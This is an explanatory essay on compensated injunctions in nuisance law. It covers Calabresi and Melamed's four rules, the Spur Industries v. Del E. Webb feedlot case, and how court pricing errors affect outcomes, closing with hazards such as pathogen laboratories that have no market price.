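# Compensated injunctions: paying a hazardous actor to stop

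## The four rules and what the fourth one does

A compensated injunction orders someone to stop an activity and is conditional on, or comes with, payment to that person. The idea comes from nuisance law, which applies when one landowner's smoke, noise or smell interferes with the next landowner's use of her land more than neighbours have to put up with. A court that finds a nuisance has traditionally either issued an injunction or awarded damages, which is money for the harm. Both remedies put the cost on the person who caused the nuisance. Under a compensated injunction, the activity ends and the people who wanted it ended pay. Courts rarely order this, but the question of who bears the cost of stopping arises whenever somebody wants to halt a lawful and hazardous enterprise, whether a cattle feedlot or a company training the most capable AI systems.

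Most of the vocabulary comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a 1972 Harvard Law Review article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. They observe that when two uses conflict, the state has to side with one of them, because if it does nothing the stronger party wins. The party the state sides with holds an entitlement, such as a right to clean air or a right to pollute.

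The state must then decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule it changes hands only if its holder agrees to a price. Under a liability rule another party may take it by paying a price that a court or other public body sets, and the holder's complaint that she would have asked for more does her no good. One house can have both kinds of protection. Its owner can turn away any private buyer, yet the state may take the house for a road and pay its assessed value. (Calabresi and Melamed also discuss inalienability, under which the holder may not sell the entitlement at all.)

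A liability rule lets people lose what they hold against their will, but it can also bring about worthwhile transfers that bargaining would not. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a park. A thousand people each own a parcel of land that they value at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to have a park there. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everyone better off, but it may never happen. Each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the $2 million surplus, and each townsperson has a reason to free ride by claiming not to care about the park and leaving others to pay for it. Such obstacles to a bargain are called transaction costs. A public body can avoid them by setting the price of the parcels and taxing the townspeople for the benefit, but it may get the values wrong. An owner who swears that his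 parcel is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing, or he may love the place, and the difficulty of telling which is an assessment cost.

### One plant, one neighbour

Apply both choices to a polluting plant and its neighbour, and four rules result.

| | Property rule: the holder may refuse to sell | Liability rule: the other side may take at a set price |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour holds the entitlement | Rule one: the neighbour can stop the plant, which must buy her consent if it wants to go on | Rule two: the plant can go on if it pays the neighbour damages |
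| The plant holds the entitlement | Rule three: the plant can go on, and the neighbour must buy its consent if she wants it to stop | Rule four: the neighbour can stop the plant if she pays what stopping costs it |

Suppose that stopping the pollution would cost the plant 100. *Property Rules and Liability Rules* (Krier and Schwab, 1995) defines this cost as that of the plant's cheapest option, whether cleaning up at source, giving up some business, moving, or a mixture of these. Suppose also that the pollution causes the neighbour 120 in harm, that the court can value either side's loss correctly, and that the two parties cannot strike a bargain, perhaps because they no longer speak to each other. The last column of the next table shows the results when the harm is 80 instead.

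| Rule | Who decides | Harm of 120 | Harm of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (injunction) | The neighbour | The plant stops and loses 100; nobody pays | The plant stops and loses 100; nobody pays |
| Two (damages) | The plant | The plant stops and loses 100, since damages would cost it 120 | The plant pays the neighbour 80 and goes on |
| Three (no nuisance) | The plant | The plant goes on; the neighbour suffers 120 | The plant goes on; the neighbour suffers 80 |
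| Four (compensated injunction) | The neighbour | The neighbour pays the plant 100 and it stops | The neighbour keeps her money and suffers 80; the plant goes on |

Stopping is cheaper when the harm is 120, and carrying on is cheaper when it is 80. Both liability rules produce the cheaper outcome in each case. The injunction wastes 20 when the harm is 80 by closing a plant that should stay open, and the finding of no nuisance wastes 20 when the harm is 120 by keeping open a plant that should stop.

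If the parties can bargain, then under rule one, with harm of 80, the plant's owner will pay up to 100 to keep operating and the neighbour will accept anything above 80, so they settle and the plant stays open. Under rule three, with harm of 120, the neighbour will offer up to 120 and the owner will accept anything over 100, so the plant stops. The economist Ronald Coase had made the general point in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will correct a court's mistake by trading. But the rule still determines who bears the cost. With harm of 120, the plant stops under all four rules if the parties can bargain, but its owner is 100 poorer under rules one and two, while the neighbour is 100 poorer under rule four. She may lose even more under rule three, because the owner can ask for 119.

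Damages and rule four also require different evidence. A court awarding damages has to value the neighbour's harm. A court applying rule four has to value the plant's loss from stopping, but not the harm, because the neighbour knows the harm and will pay only if it exceeds the plant's loss. This assumes that the court values the loss correctly and that there is only one neighbour, and real disputes seldom meet both conditions.

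### Calabresi and Melamed's case for rule four

Calabresi and Melamed found the fourth rule by reworking the three possibilities that writers on pollution, including the legal scholar Frank Michelman, had already considered. The court could forbid the pollution, allow it on payment of damages, or allow it outright. Calabresi and Melamed restated these as choices about who holds an entitlement and how the law protects it. This left one unused combination, in which the polluter holds the entitlement but only a liability rule protects it. They described the result as "partial eminent domain coupled with a benefits tax". Eminent domain is the American term for compulsory purchase by the state, and a benefits tax is a charge on those who gain, like the one on the townspeople who want the park.

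Calabresi and Melamed argue for rule four partly on grounds of uncertainty. A judge who knows which side can end the conflict more cheaply can give the entitlement to the other side. Often the judge does not know, and there are too many parties to bargain. The usual answer was to make the plant pay damages, on the reasoning that if it could not afford them, the pollution was not worth its cost. But the judge may have no reason to prefer that the plant should pay. Rule four makes the neighbours pay instead, which tests whether they think clean air is worth the price. A judge who has both tests available can choose who pays on other grounds, such as the cost of finding the facts. The harm to hundreds of households may be very hard to value, while the loss to one factory may be fairly easy to establish, though Calabresi and Melamed add that the reverse can also be true.

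Their best-known example concerns distribution. A factory burns cheap coal and pollutes a very wealthy part of town. It employs many low-paid workers, and its product sells mainly to the poor. Suppose society wants wealth to be more equal. An injunction might be efficient if the smoke hurts the homeowners more than cheap coal saves the factory, but the cost would fall on the workers and customers. Damages might well have the same effect by driving the factory out of business or cutting its output. A finding of no nuisance protects the workers, but the smoke continues even where better coal would cost less than the harm, because the homeowners cannot organise to pay for the change. Under rule four, the homeowners can compel the factory to burn better coal, but they must pay the extra cost. If the factory was there before the houses, rule four also respects any claim it has from arriving first.

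Calabresi and Melamed invented the example and chose its facts to suit their argument, and they admit that one could build an equally good case for any of the rules. The result depends mostly on two of those facts. The first is that the victims are rich and the people who depend on the polluter are poor; if this were reversed, the distributional argument would favour damages. The second is that the factory changes its fuel and stays open. Had the homeowners wanted it shut, their money would have gone to the factory's owner, and the workers would have received none of it unless somebody arranged that separately. The example shows only that a court or legislature confined to the older three rules may have to choose between an efficient result and a fair one where a fourth rule would have delivered both.

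Calabresi and Melamed thought earlier scholars had missed rule four because of the courts' procedures. If only those who sue have to pay, everyone else who benefits free rides, and if all who benefit must pay, a judge has to work out how much each gained. Courts therefore hardly ever imposed rule four, and scholars who learned nuisance law by reading cases never came across it. Calabresi and Melamed suggested that outside the courts it might be the most common device of all. A town applies it when it uses eminent domain to end a land use that its zoning no longer permits and compensates the owner. A town does something similar without cash when it requires a developer to give up land for a park and lets him build more densely on the rest.

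Rule four was less novel than later writers claimed. Krier and Schwab wrote that it seemed never to have occurred to a single legal scholar in centuries of commentary, which made it more striking that the Arizona Supreme Court ordered something very like it in the same year, in Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb. But James Atwood, a law student, had discussed the possibility of a similar outcome in the Stanford Law Review in 1969. Calabresi himself pointed this out at a twenty-fifth-anniversary symposium, as Ayres and Goldbart (2001) report in *Optimal Delegation and Decoupling in the Design of Liability Rules*. Levmore (1997), in *Unifying remedies*, also credits Atwood. He thinks the rule became famous because readers wanted some proof that the new framework could reveal things the old categories had hidden, and rule four provided it. He adds that the split decision, in which one side wins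 and then has to pay, infuriated some readers as much as it charmed others.

### Buyouts, compulsory purchase and damages

A buyout is any payment to an enterprise in return for closing or giving up an activity. In a voluntary buyout, rule three protects the actor, which may refuse or demand far more than it stands to lose. Rule four removes that power, so the plant receives its 100 whether or not it agrees.

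Schemes in which a government offers polluters money to clean up fall between these. Calabresi and Melamed call them hybrids, because the polluter must consent to the deal but the taxpayers who fund it need not. Because each side of a transaction can be free or compelled, they count eight possible rules rather than four. In the plain form of rule four, the seller is compelled and the buyer is willing. If a city council orders the closure and taxes every household that benefits, both are compelled.

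Rule four most closely resembles compulsory purchase by the state. In both, payment follows an official valuation and the owner cannot refuse. But the state normally takes the property itself to use it, whereas under rule four the plant keeps its land and loses only the right to carry on one activity there. A public authority starts a compulsory purchase, while the people suffering the harm invoke rule four and pay the compensation. This distinction is not always clear, since private companies sometimes hold the power of eminent domain. Guan (2021), in *Property Rights and Involuntary Contracting*, describes a 1929 Kansas case in which a railway that wanted room for new track took the road and pipeline route a chemical manufacturer relied on. The case shows that compensation for a forced stop can include a way to continue elsewhere, because the railway used the same power to take extra land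 from a neighbouring owner, gave the manufacturer a new route across it, and covered various relocation costs.

Under a damages rule, the plant pays its neighbour and may keep polluting, so she is compensated but still has to put up with the smoke. Under rule four, she pays the plant and it has to stop.

"Compensated injunction" is a slightly wider term than "rule four". It also covers a court order that makes the plant stop and the neighbour pay, leaving neither a choice. Under rule four, the neighbour can see the price and choose to live with the pollution instead.

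### An option to buy

Starting from that choice, several scholars in the 1990s developed another reading of the rules, which Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, took furthest. In finance, a call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price whether or not the owner wants to sell. Ayres and the physicist Goldbart observe that both liability rules work like call options. Under rule two, the plant holds a call on the neighbour's clean air. Under rule four, the neighbour holds a call on the plant's right to pollute, which she can exercise for 100 in the example above. They treat a property rule as the extreme case, with a price so high that nobody would exercise the option.

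A put option is a right to sell at a fixed price. If the plant held a put, it could choose to stop and collect a set sum from the neighbour, even if she had never asked it to stop. The neighbour pays the plant, as under rule four, but the plant makes the decision instead of the neighbour. People arguing about "paying polluters to stop" can easily miss this distinction, and Ayres and Goldbart think that earlier discussion concentrated on who pays and neglected who chooses.

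Ayres's summary of his book *Optional Law* (2005) gives a numerical example that amounts to a defence of rule four. A court believes that an entitlement is worth between 5 and 105 to the plaintiff and between 40 and 60 to the defendant, with every value in each range equally likely. The averages are 55 and 50, so a court that had to award it outright would pick the plaintiff and expect a value of 55. Ayres would leave it with the defendant and let the plaintiff take it for 50. She will do so whenever it is worth more than 50 to her, which happens 55% of the time, and it is then worth 77.5 to her on average. Otherwise the defendant keeps it, at an average value to him of 50. The expected value rises to about 65 because the decision goes to the plaintiff, whose valuation the court is less sure of.

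In *Protecting Property with Legal Remedies* (1998), Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticised the use of financial economics to extend Calabresi and Melamed's table. *Optional Law in Property* argues that liability rules differ in kind from financial options, and that in property law rules three and four are either unnecessary or inefficient, partly because property rules make better use of the parties' private information where bargaining is easy. That may well be right for two neighbours who can talk to each other, but Calabresi and Melamed recommended liability rules for cases where thousands of people breathe the same smoke and have no practical way to make the factory an offer.

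## Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972) is the standard example of a court closing a business and making somebody else pay for the closure. The court closed a cattle feedlot, where cattle are fattened in pens before slaughter, and made the company building a retirement town beside it pay. Calabresi and Melamed chose the facts of their coal-burning factory to suit their argument, but *Spur* was a real dispute, and its facts fit rule four less neatly than its reputation suggests.

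### The feedlot and the town

The land lay 14 or 15 miles west of Phoenix, in an area farmed since about 1911. In 1956 Spur's two predecessors on the site began feeding cattle half a mile south of Olive Avenue. By the spring of 1959 they had about 8,000 head on 35 acres, and there were 25 feedlots and dairies within seven miles.

In May 1959 the Del E. Webb Development Company began planning Sun City, for which it bought 20,000 acres of farmland at $750 an acre, or $15 million in all. Land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000 an acre at the time, according to Collins's 1973 Arizona Law Review comment, *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant*. The low price attracted the company, as did the success of Youngtown, a retirement community that had opened nearby in 1954.

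The feedlot and the town then grew at the same time. Webb put its first homes on sale in January 1960, about two and a half miles north of the pens, and by May it had 450 to 500 houses finished or under construction. Spur bought the feedlot that year and by 1962 had expanded it from 35 acres to 114. Webb did not yet think the smell was a problem and kept building southward. Thomas Breen, who ran its housing division, testified that the problem became serious in about 1963, when the company discussed not building on the southwestern part of its land because buyers were resisting. He agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Webb had planned to keep building until buyers' resistance made it impossible to go further.

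By December 1967 the town had reached Olive Avenue, and the pens were within 500 feet of the road on the other side. Webb sued, claiming the feedlot had made more than 1,300 lots unfit to sell for housing. Spur was by then feeding 20,000 to 30,000 cattle. Each produced 35 to 40 pounds of wet manure a day, or over a million pounds for a herd of 30,000. The Arizona Supreme Court accepted that Spur managed the pens well, but the flies and smell still kept some residents from the outdoor life Webb had advertised.

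### Talks, trial and a chemical screen

The two companies had tried to settle the matter privately. Local newspapers followed the dispute for more than five years, up to the News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973), an editorial on its last reported ruling. In 1967 they carried a statement from the president of the Sun City Homeowners Association, who said that Webb had approached Spur about buying its land but the talks had failed. A sale would have been an ordinary buyout under rule three. The dispute involved only two parties, both companies with lawyers, and one piece of land, so Coase's argument leads one to expect a deal. The statement gave no reason for the failure, but each side may have expected to win in court.

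The residents had no more success. Their committee suggested that Spur move the cattle to Tolleson, where it already used some feedlots, but Spur replied that people there would object to the smell too. The committee then heard from a chemical company whose product was supposed to remove odours. The committee said Spur promised to try it on five acres, then on 75 acres, then on a different 75 acres, but never did. In December 1967, 29 property owners filed suits seeking a total of $464,165. By 1970 the press put the residents' claims at $5 million.

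Judge Kenneth Chatwin announced in Webb's case in September 1970 that the feedlot was a public nuisance, and he ordered Spur to close it in three stages. The pens within half a mile of Olive Avenue had to close by the end of the year, those further south by the end of April 1971, and the rest by August 1971. Spur could keep its feed mill. Chatwin also held that a state licence to run a feedlot did not entitle the holder to run one that was a nuisance, and he dismissed Spur's claim for compensation from Webb. This was rule one of the four, a plain injunction with the polluter bearing the whole cost.

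About three weeks after the announcement, Spur said it had solved the odour problem. It had laid 1,600 feet of pipe around the pens nearest the houses, and when the wind blew toward Sun City, a switch attached to a weather vane released a vapour that neutralised the odour and left a faint scent of wintergreen. The system had cost about $4,000 to install and would cost some $12,000 a year to run. Spur had been testing it for five months, so the tests began about two and a half years after the residents sued.

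These sums are far smaller than the loss Spur expected from closing, which its lawyer, Mark Wilmer, put at nearly $2 million. If the screen worked, it was the cheapest way to end the harm. Spur's stopping cost was then only $4,000 for installation and about $12,000 a year, and a court that paid Spur to leave would have greatly overpaid. But the evidence for the screen came from Spur's own officers, who had driven to Sun City after heavy rain and smelled nothing. Even if the vapour neutralised the odour, it would have done nothing about the flies, the other half of Webb's complaint.

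Chatwin signed the formal judgment in February 1971 and gave Spur until the end of the month to clear the first pens. Spur's lawyers asked the Supreme Court for a delay, saying that the first stage involved 10,000 nearly fattened cattle that would lose a great deal of weight if moved. The Chief Justice asked whether Spur had made no plans in case it lost. Its lawyer answered that it had thought about losing but did not think one judge should make the decision. The court granted the delay. Spur nevertheless agreed, in one of these side proceedings, to shut down during the appeal without giving up its case, so the cattle were gone before the Supreme Court decided who should pay for the move.

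### Coming to the nuisance

Spur mainly argued that Webb had known about the cattle, or should have, when it bought the land. Lawyers call this defense "coming to the nuisance". In its strict form, it bars a person who moves next to an existing nuisance from complaining about it, because she chose the place as it was. In *Of Time and Feedlots*, a review of the case twenty years later, law professor Reynolds traces the doctrine to the maxim that a person who consents to a risk cannot complain of the injury.

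Most American courts reject the strict form of the doctrine. They treat the order of arrival as one fact among several in deciding whether the defendant is using his land reasonably. Reynolds cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, alongside this majority view. Collins gives the two usual reasons for rejecting the strict form. Someone could set up a piggery in empty country and subject all the surrounding land to the smell for ever, without paying anyone. The neighbours' land would also lose value permanently, since buyers pay less for a plot where they have no right to object. In the doctrine's favour, some writers think that arriving first gives a person a moral claim, and some point out that the doctrine discourages people from building where they are bound to suffer.

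The doctrine has hardly any force against a public nuisance, one that harms a whole community, even in courts that otherwise favor it. A public nuisance is traditionally a crime, and starting early does not give anyone the right to commit one. The doctrine has also weakened over time, and some courts ignore it altogether. Reynolds gives the example of a 1976 Nebraska decision that gave no weight to the fact that a feedlot was already operating when the plaintiffs moved in.

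Legislatures have moved the other way. Under an Indiana statute that Reynolds quotes, a farm or factory that has run for more than a year cannot become a nuisance because the neighbourhood has changed, provided it was not a nuisance when it began and its hours and type of operation have stayed much the same. Rule three applies to a feedlot with that protection, so a developer who wants it gone has to buy it out.

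### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Justice James Duke Cameron, writing for a unanimous court in March 1972, first considered whether the feedlot was a nuisance. An Arizona statute made it a public nuisance to keep, in a populous area, a place that bred flies or other insects capable of carrying disease. Sun City had made the area populous, so the feedlot's once lawful business had become unlawful even though the kind of work it did had not changed. The feedlot was both a public and a private nuisance to the residents.

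Webb could bring the case because its lost sales were an injury beyond what the public suffered. Collins explains that this let Webb argue on the public's behalf as well. Cameron wrote that if Webb had been the only party harmed, the court would have felt justified in refusing it any relief, because it had come to the nuisance. But the people who had bought homes in Sun City were harmed too, and the court upheld the injunction for their sake.

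Cameron's ruling departed from both the strict doctrine and the majority view. He held that Webb was entitled to the injunction but was liable to Spur for having made it necessary. Spur had to leave "not because of any wrongdoing" on its part but because courts must protect the public. Webb had taken advantage of low rural land prices and large available tracts to build a town, bringing people to the nuisance "to the foreseeable detriment of Spur". It therefore had to pay Spur "a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down". The court sent the case back to the trial judge to set the sum. In its closing order, it acknowledged that the result "may appear novel" and left each side to bear its own legal costs.

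Coming to the nuisance had been an all-or-nothing defence. Cameron used it to decide who would pay for the injunction, but not whether to grant one.

Collins noticed an odd consequence of the distinction between Webb and the residents. Every resident had also moved to Sun City after the feedlot was there. If coming to the nuisance bars an individual but not the public, each resident who sued for damages should have lost, even though the residents together were entitled to have the feedlot closed. Reynolds finds this less strange, because courts had long refused to apply the doctrine to public nuisances.

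### Foreseeability

Cameron limited the remedy to cases where a developer had, "with foreseeability", brought into a farming or industrial area the population that made it necessary to close a lawful business. If a city gradually spread toward a feedlot on its outskirts, he wrote, the owner would have to bear the cost of closing, even though the feedlot had also been there before its neighbours.

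Payment therefore depended on which party could have foreseen the conflict, not merely on Spur having been there first. A person who sets up a feedlot at the edge of a growing city can expect houses and should allow for them. In Cameron's view, nobody in 1956 could have expected a complete new city to be built beside the pens, whereas Webb could see the cattle when it bought the land.

The weak point in Cameron's reasoning is timing. He asked what Spur and its predecessors could have foreseen when they located there, but Spur itself bought the feedlot in 1960, the year Sun City homes went on sale, and most of the 114 acres were new pens. Webb's lawyer, Dennis Marlowe, argued at trial that his client could not have foreseen this expansion. Spur's lawyers replied that the feedlot had grown by about 300 per cent and the town by several thousand per cent. Both were right, and a court that weighed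 both points might have ordered Webb to pay for closing the original 35 acres and left Spur to bear the cost of closing the rest. Youngtown, a retirement community that Webb had not built, raises a similar difficulty because it stood about two miles from the site two years before the first cattle arrived.

Collins doubted that foreseeability was necessary at all, and the answer depends on the legal basis for the payment, which the court did not spell out. He found three candidates:

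- **Unjust enrichment.** Closing the feedlot turned Webb's unsaleable lots into saleable ones at Spur's expense, and it would be unfair for Webb to keep the whole gain. This holds whether or not Webb foresaw the conflict. But a developer that had already sold all its lots would gain nothing and perhaps owe nothing, and the gain might cap the payment.
- **Active and passive negligence.** A party who is liable only because of a passive role can recover from the one who actively caused the harm. On this basis Webb's fault matters, so foreseeability does too, and Spur must be free of fault itself.
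- **Indemnity.** Both companies had a duty not to endanger public health, the duty arose only because Webb brought the public there, and Spur discharged it by closing. Webb should therefore reimburse Spur. Fault plays no part in this, apart from the requirement that Spur's own conduct was not wrongful.

Collins thought the court had relied on indemnity, since Cameron used the word. The opinion was ambiguous about how much Spur should receive. The court promised Spur "a reasonable amount" of its costs, which could mean only a share, but in the next paragraph it told the trial judge to assess the damages that Spur suffered as a reasonable and direct result of the injunction, which sounds like the whole loss. Indemnity would settle the ambiguity because it shifts an entire loss from one party to another, so on that theory Spur should have received all of it.

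### The residents' claims and the missing sum

The residents' suits for damages were still pending. Spur asked the trial court to make Webb reimburse it for anything it might have to pay them, arguing that Webb should have warned its buyers about the smell. The trial court dismissed this claim, and in February 1973 the Supreme Court reinstated it by four votes to one. Cameron, writing again for the majority, said that the 1972 decision had settled only whether the feedlot must close and who would pay for closing it. A trial would have to decide whether each of the more than 400 plaintiffs had suffered damage, and whether Webb's conduct toward that plaintiff obliged it to cover Spur's liability.

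The News-Sun reported that Webb would have to pay part of the damages if the residents won. The ruling only allowed Spur to make its case against Webb and fixed no share. The paper also counted only about 145 plaintiffs. Its editorial objected that people who sue should be able to choose whom they sue. The residents' connection to Webb was awkward, since Marlowe had represented both the company and the homeowners suing Spur.

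Holohan (1973), the lone dissenter in *Spur Feeding Co. v. Superior Court of Maricopa Cty*, attacked both the 1972 decision and the new one. He argued that "Spur has no right to commit a nuisance", whereas Webb had every right to develop its land. He noted that maintaining a public nuisance was a crime in Arizona and that Spur had enlarged its nuisance year by year. He warned that, under these decisions, anyone who sent smoke, fumes or stench over his neighbours might be guaranteed compensation as soon as they tried to stop him. Here he overlooked Cameron's limits, under which Spur would have received nothing had the city simply grown toward it, but his point about Spur's expansion is harder to answer.

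The amount Webb finally paid is not documented. The Supreme Court left the sum to the trial judge, and it appears in neither of the court's two opinions nor in the local press coverage, which runs to February 1973. The only figure for Spur's loss is "nearly $2 million", which Wilmer gave while arguing for a delay and had reason to overstate. The outcome of the residents' damages suits is also undocumented. Because of these gaps, the best-known compensated injunction provides no evidence of how well a court can price the closure of a business.

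### Was it rule four?

Like many law teachers, Krier and Schwab present Spur as the real-life example of rule four, but they add a doubt in a footnote. Under rule four, the neighbour can see the price and decide not to pay it, but Webb could not. The Supreme Court affirmed the permanent injunction outright and ordered a later hearing on the amount, so Webb was bound to pay before anyone knew how much. Reynolds describes the payment as a condition of the injunction, which would bring the case closer to rule four, but the closing order did not make the injunction lapse if Webb declined to pay.

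Calabresi and Melamed valued testing whether those who want an activity to stop think it worth the cost. The case did not provide that test because nobody could refuse, so we can only guess at the result. A loss of $2 million, spread over the 1,300 lots that Webb could not sell, comes to about $1,500 a lot. The first 29 homeowners to sue claimed that the smell had reduced each property's value by $1,000 to $8,500. On these figures, closing the feedlot was probably worthwhile, but they all come from parties to the litigation.

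The case also differs from Calabresi and Melamed's example in who pays. In their example, the homeowners who breathe the smoke pay for cleaner coal, whereas the Arizona residents who breathed the smell paid nothing and were not parties to the suit. Webb had lost sales, but the court said that this injury alone would not have entitled it to relief. Webb paid because it had caused the conflict. If the residents or a public health officer had sued instead, nothing in Cameron's reasoning would have required them to compensate Spur.

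The four rules assume one entitlement with one holder, but Spur's rights depended on who was complaining. It could have kept operating if only Webb had objected, as under rule three, but the public was entitled to have it stopped, as under rule one. The court stopped the feedlot for the public's benefit and made Webb, the developer, pay. This was a compensated injunction in the wider sense of the term, but the case is weak authority for the view that victims should pay a hazardous business to stop.

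### Reception

Commentators have praised the decision more than courts have followed it. Reynolds reports praise for its fairness to a business that had done nothing wrong when it started, and for encouraging developers who expect to pay such compensation to choose their sites more carefully. He compares it with Boomer v. Atlantic Cement, in which New York's highest court in 1970 let a cement plant go on polluting if it paid its neighbours permanent damages. He prefers the Arizona remedy where serious harm to the public would otherwise continue. He also thinks it is easier to calculate, since a judge can estimate the cost of moving a business more readily than the value of living without cement dust. In 1986 the legal scholar Jeff Lewin published a long article on compensated injunctions in the Iowa Law Review, as part of a turn toward economic analysis in nuisance law.

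The remedy remained nearly unique in the courts. Reynolds noted in 1992 that lawyers often mentioned Spur as the only case in which a party forced to give up a nuisance had a right to reimbursement. The nearest precedent anyone had found was an 1889 Pennsylvania dispute in which a city that wanted a mill dam removed had to remove it at its own expense, and a higher court reversed that decision on other grounds. The United States Supreme Court mentioned Spur and Boomer in 1982 as examples of ingenuity in devising remedies. Arizona courts have cited Spur on what counts as a public nuisance and on lost sales as a special injury.

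Cameron's own restriction explains some of this. Reynolds thought it too cautious, but he also expected courts to limit the remedy to cases where a nuisance seriously disturbs the public and the plaintiff has come to it. Such cases are uncommon, and statutes like Indiana's keep some of them out of court.

Sun City also had the unusual advantage that one company stood to gain from the closure, could afford to pay for it, and could hope to recover the money by selling its lots. The homeowners had no comparable means. At the end of 1967 the president of their association said that more than $100 million of property was at stake, while the fund for experts and other lawsuit expenses stood at nearly $3,000. Buying out Spur at Wilmer's figure would have required about $130 from each of the roughly 15,000 people living in Sun City in 1970.

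## Who should choose, and how many victims can pay

Nobody established how much the flies and smell cost the people of Sun City or how much Spur stood to lose by closing, so we can't tell whether $130 a head would have been a good bargain for the residents.

Let H be the harm an activity will do if it continues, and C the cost of stopping it. In a one-off decision that affects nobody else, stopping is efficient when H exceeds C. The court must estimate C under rule four and H under a damages rule. The party that then chooses, the victim under rule four and the actor under a damages rule, compares that estimate with its own loss, which it is assumed to know already.

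### What stopping costs society

The payment itself does not count in this test because it is only a transfer. If a neighbour pays a plant 100 to close, she is 100 poorer and its owner is 100 richer. Society does lose the benefits the activity would have produced, and whatever it costs to raise the money.

C is only an approximation of those lost benefits. The plant's customers may have to pay more elsewhere and its workers may spend months looking for jobs, but the price under rule four covers only the owner's loss. In the other direction, a rival may take over some of the plant's customers. Part of the owner's lost profit then becomes the rival's gain, and C overstates what society has given up. (The rival may also bring back some of the harm.)

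Raising the money has costs of its own. A tax needs collectors, and it discourages some work and trade that would have been worth doing. Collecting voluntary contributions also costs money. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a park worth $10 million to the town and $8 million to the landowners. They suppose that it would cost $1 million to keep non-payers out, and $500,000 in advertising and cocktail parties to persuade the owners to name their true prices. The park would still be worth having at a total cost of $9.5 million. But if a public body could have valued the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, the town would have wasted money by using the market.

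These costs can change whether a closure is worthwhile. Suppose that closing a plant costs its owner $100,000 and its customers $5,000, that the pollution does $120,000 of harm, and that each tax dollar raised to pay the owner costs society another 20 cents. An injunction without compensation would cost society $105,000, which is less than the harm it prevents, but compensating the owner would raise the cost to $125,000, which is more. In a close case, compensating the owner may be fair but still make an efficient closure inefficient.

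### When the court gets the price wrong

Suppose the plant's stopping cost is 100 and the neighbour's harm is 120. If the court overestimates the stopping cost and sets the price at 130, she declines to pay and the smoke continues, for a net loss of 20. If her harm is only 80 and the court sets the price at 70, she pays, and the plant closes at a cost of 100 to prevent 80 of harm. The net loss is again 20, and the owner loses 30.

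Damages can lead to the wrong result when the court misjudges the harm. In an example from Krier and Schwab, a polluter could stop for $100,000 and the harm is $120,000, but the judge puts the harm at $90,000. The polluter pays the $90,000 and carries on. A judge who made the same mistake about the harm but knew the stopping cost could have ended the pollution under rule four.

Many court errors do not change the outcome. A neighbour who suffers harm of 120 will pay any price below that, so the plant stops whether the court sets the price at 75 or 115, and the error affects only how much money changes hands. Rule four produces the wrong outcome only if the true harm (H) lies between the true stopping cost (C) and the court's estimate of it. The loss to society therefore cannot exceed the court's error, so if the court overestimates C by 30, society loses at most 30. Under damages, the limit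 is the court's error about H.

This suggests that the court should price whichever loss it can estimate more accurately and let the other side choose. Calabresi and Melamed thought that this might favour either rule, depending on the facts. One reason estimates of H may be inaccurate is that courts usually measure harm to a home by the fall in its market value, which leaves out the owner's attachment to it. In a 1927 case that Krier and Schwab cite, a milling company had polluted a summer residence. Judge Learned Hand rejected the trial judge's valuation because it rested on the owner's appraisal, and he observed that a country house on which the owner has spent so much to suit his fancy is not worth what it cost. He may have been right about the market value, but that value left out part of what the owner lost.

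A company's loss from closing is mostly lost profit, which should be easier to measure, but the company keeps the accounts and, like Spur, has every reason to exaggerate. Calabresi and Melamed mention a remedy in which owners declare the value of their property in advance, pay tax on that value, and accept it as the price if somebody takes the property. A feedlot owner who overstated his loss would then pay more tax every year. Calabresi and Melamed saw serious problems with making people price everything they own, even their limbs, but this objection has less force when a company is valuing a line of business.

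Polinsky (1980) found in *Resolving Nuisance Disputes* that damages work better than injunctions when there are many litigants and it is costly to redistribute income among them. Once he allowed for courts with imperfect information, neither remedy was reliably better. The same doubt applies to rule four, since a court can also misjudge the cost of stopping.

Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, are more optimistic about liability rules for harms such as pollution and car accidents. According to Krier and Schwab, Kaplow and Shavell argue that setting damages at even a rough average of the harm makes one party weigh its own loss against the other's. For example, if the harm is equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500, the court should set damages at $1,000.

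The argument also works for rule four. Suppose that the stopping cost is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. The court sets the price at 100, and the neighbour, who suffers harm of 120, pays it. Closing the plant is a mistake if the true cost is 150, but society gains 20 on average over the three cases. Under rule three, if the parties cannot bargain, the plant stays open in all three. Krier and Schwab ask how the judge would learn the three possible costs, let alone their probabilities, and Kaplow and Shavell do not explain this in their example. But a judge usually has some evidence of a business's value, such as its past profits or the sale price of a similar one.

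### Hazards without a price

The case for rule four looks strongest when the hazard is catastrophic. A company's loss from closing is almost entirely money, and its owners cannot lose much more than the business is worth. The victims' loss may have no such limit, and some of it may be impossible to measure in money. A court that has to value only one of these losses will value the company's more accurately.

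If closing a laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen would cost its owner $10 million, and an escape would do $20 billion of harm, closing is worthwhile when the chance of an escape is greater than 1 in 2,000. A court's error in estimating the closing cost matters little, because any estimate from $8 million to $12 million puts the threshold between 1 in 2,500 and about 1 in 1,670. But if some experts put the chance of an escape at 1 in 500 and others at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is either $40 million or $2 million, and the decision depends on which experts one believes.

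Rule four does not settle that. It works for smoke because the neighbours breathe the smoke and know how much they mind it. The people living near the laboratory do not know the chance of an escape and have no experience of one. If they believe the lower figure when the higher one is true, they will refuse to pay $10 million to avoid $40 million of expected harm. The limit on waste that holds when the court misjudges C does not apply when the victims misjudge H.

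Knowing a risk's probability is not enough to determine what the risk is worth to those who bear it. Calabresi and Melamed note that a man who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a leg may want more than $100,000 for a 1 in 10 chance, and more than $1 million to sell the leg. Scaling up the price of a small risk in proportion can therefore greatly understate the price of a large one.

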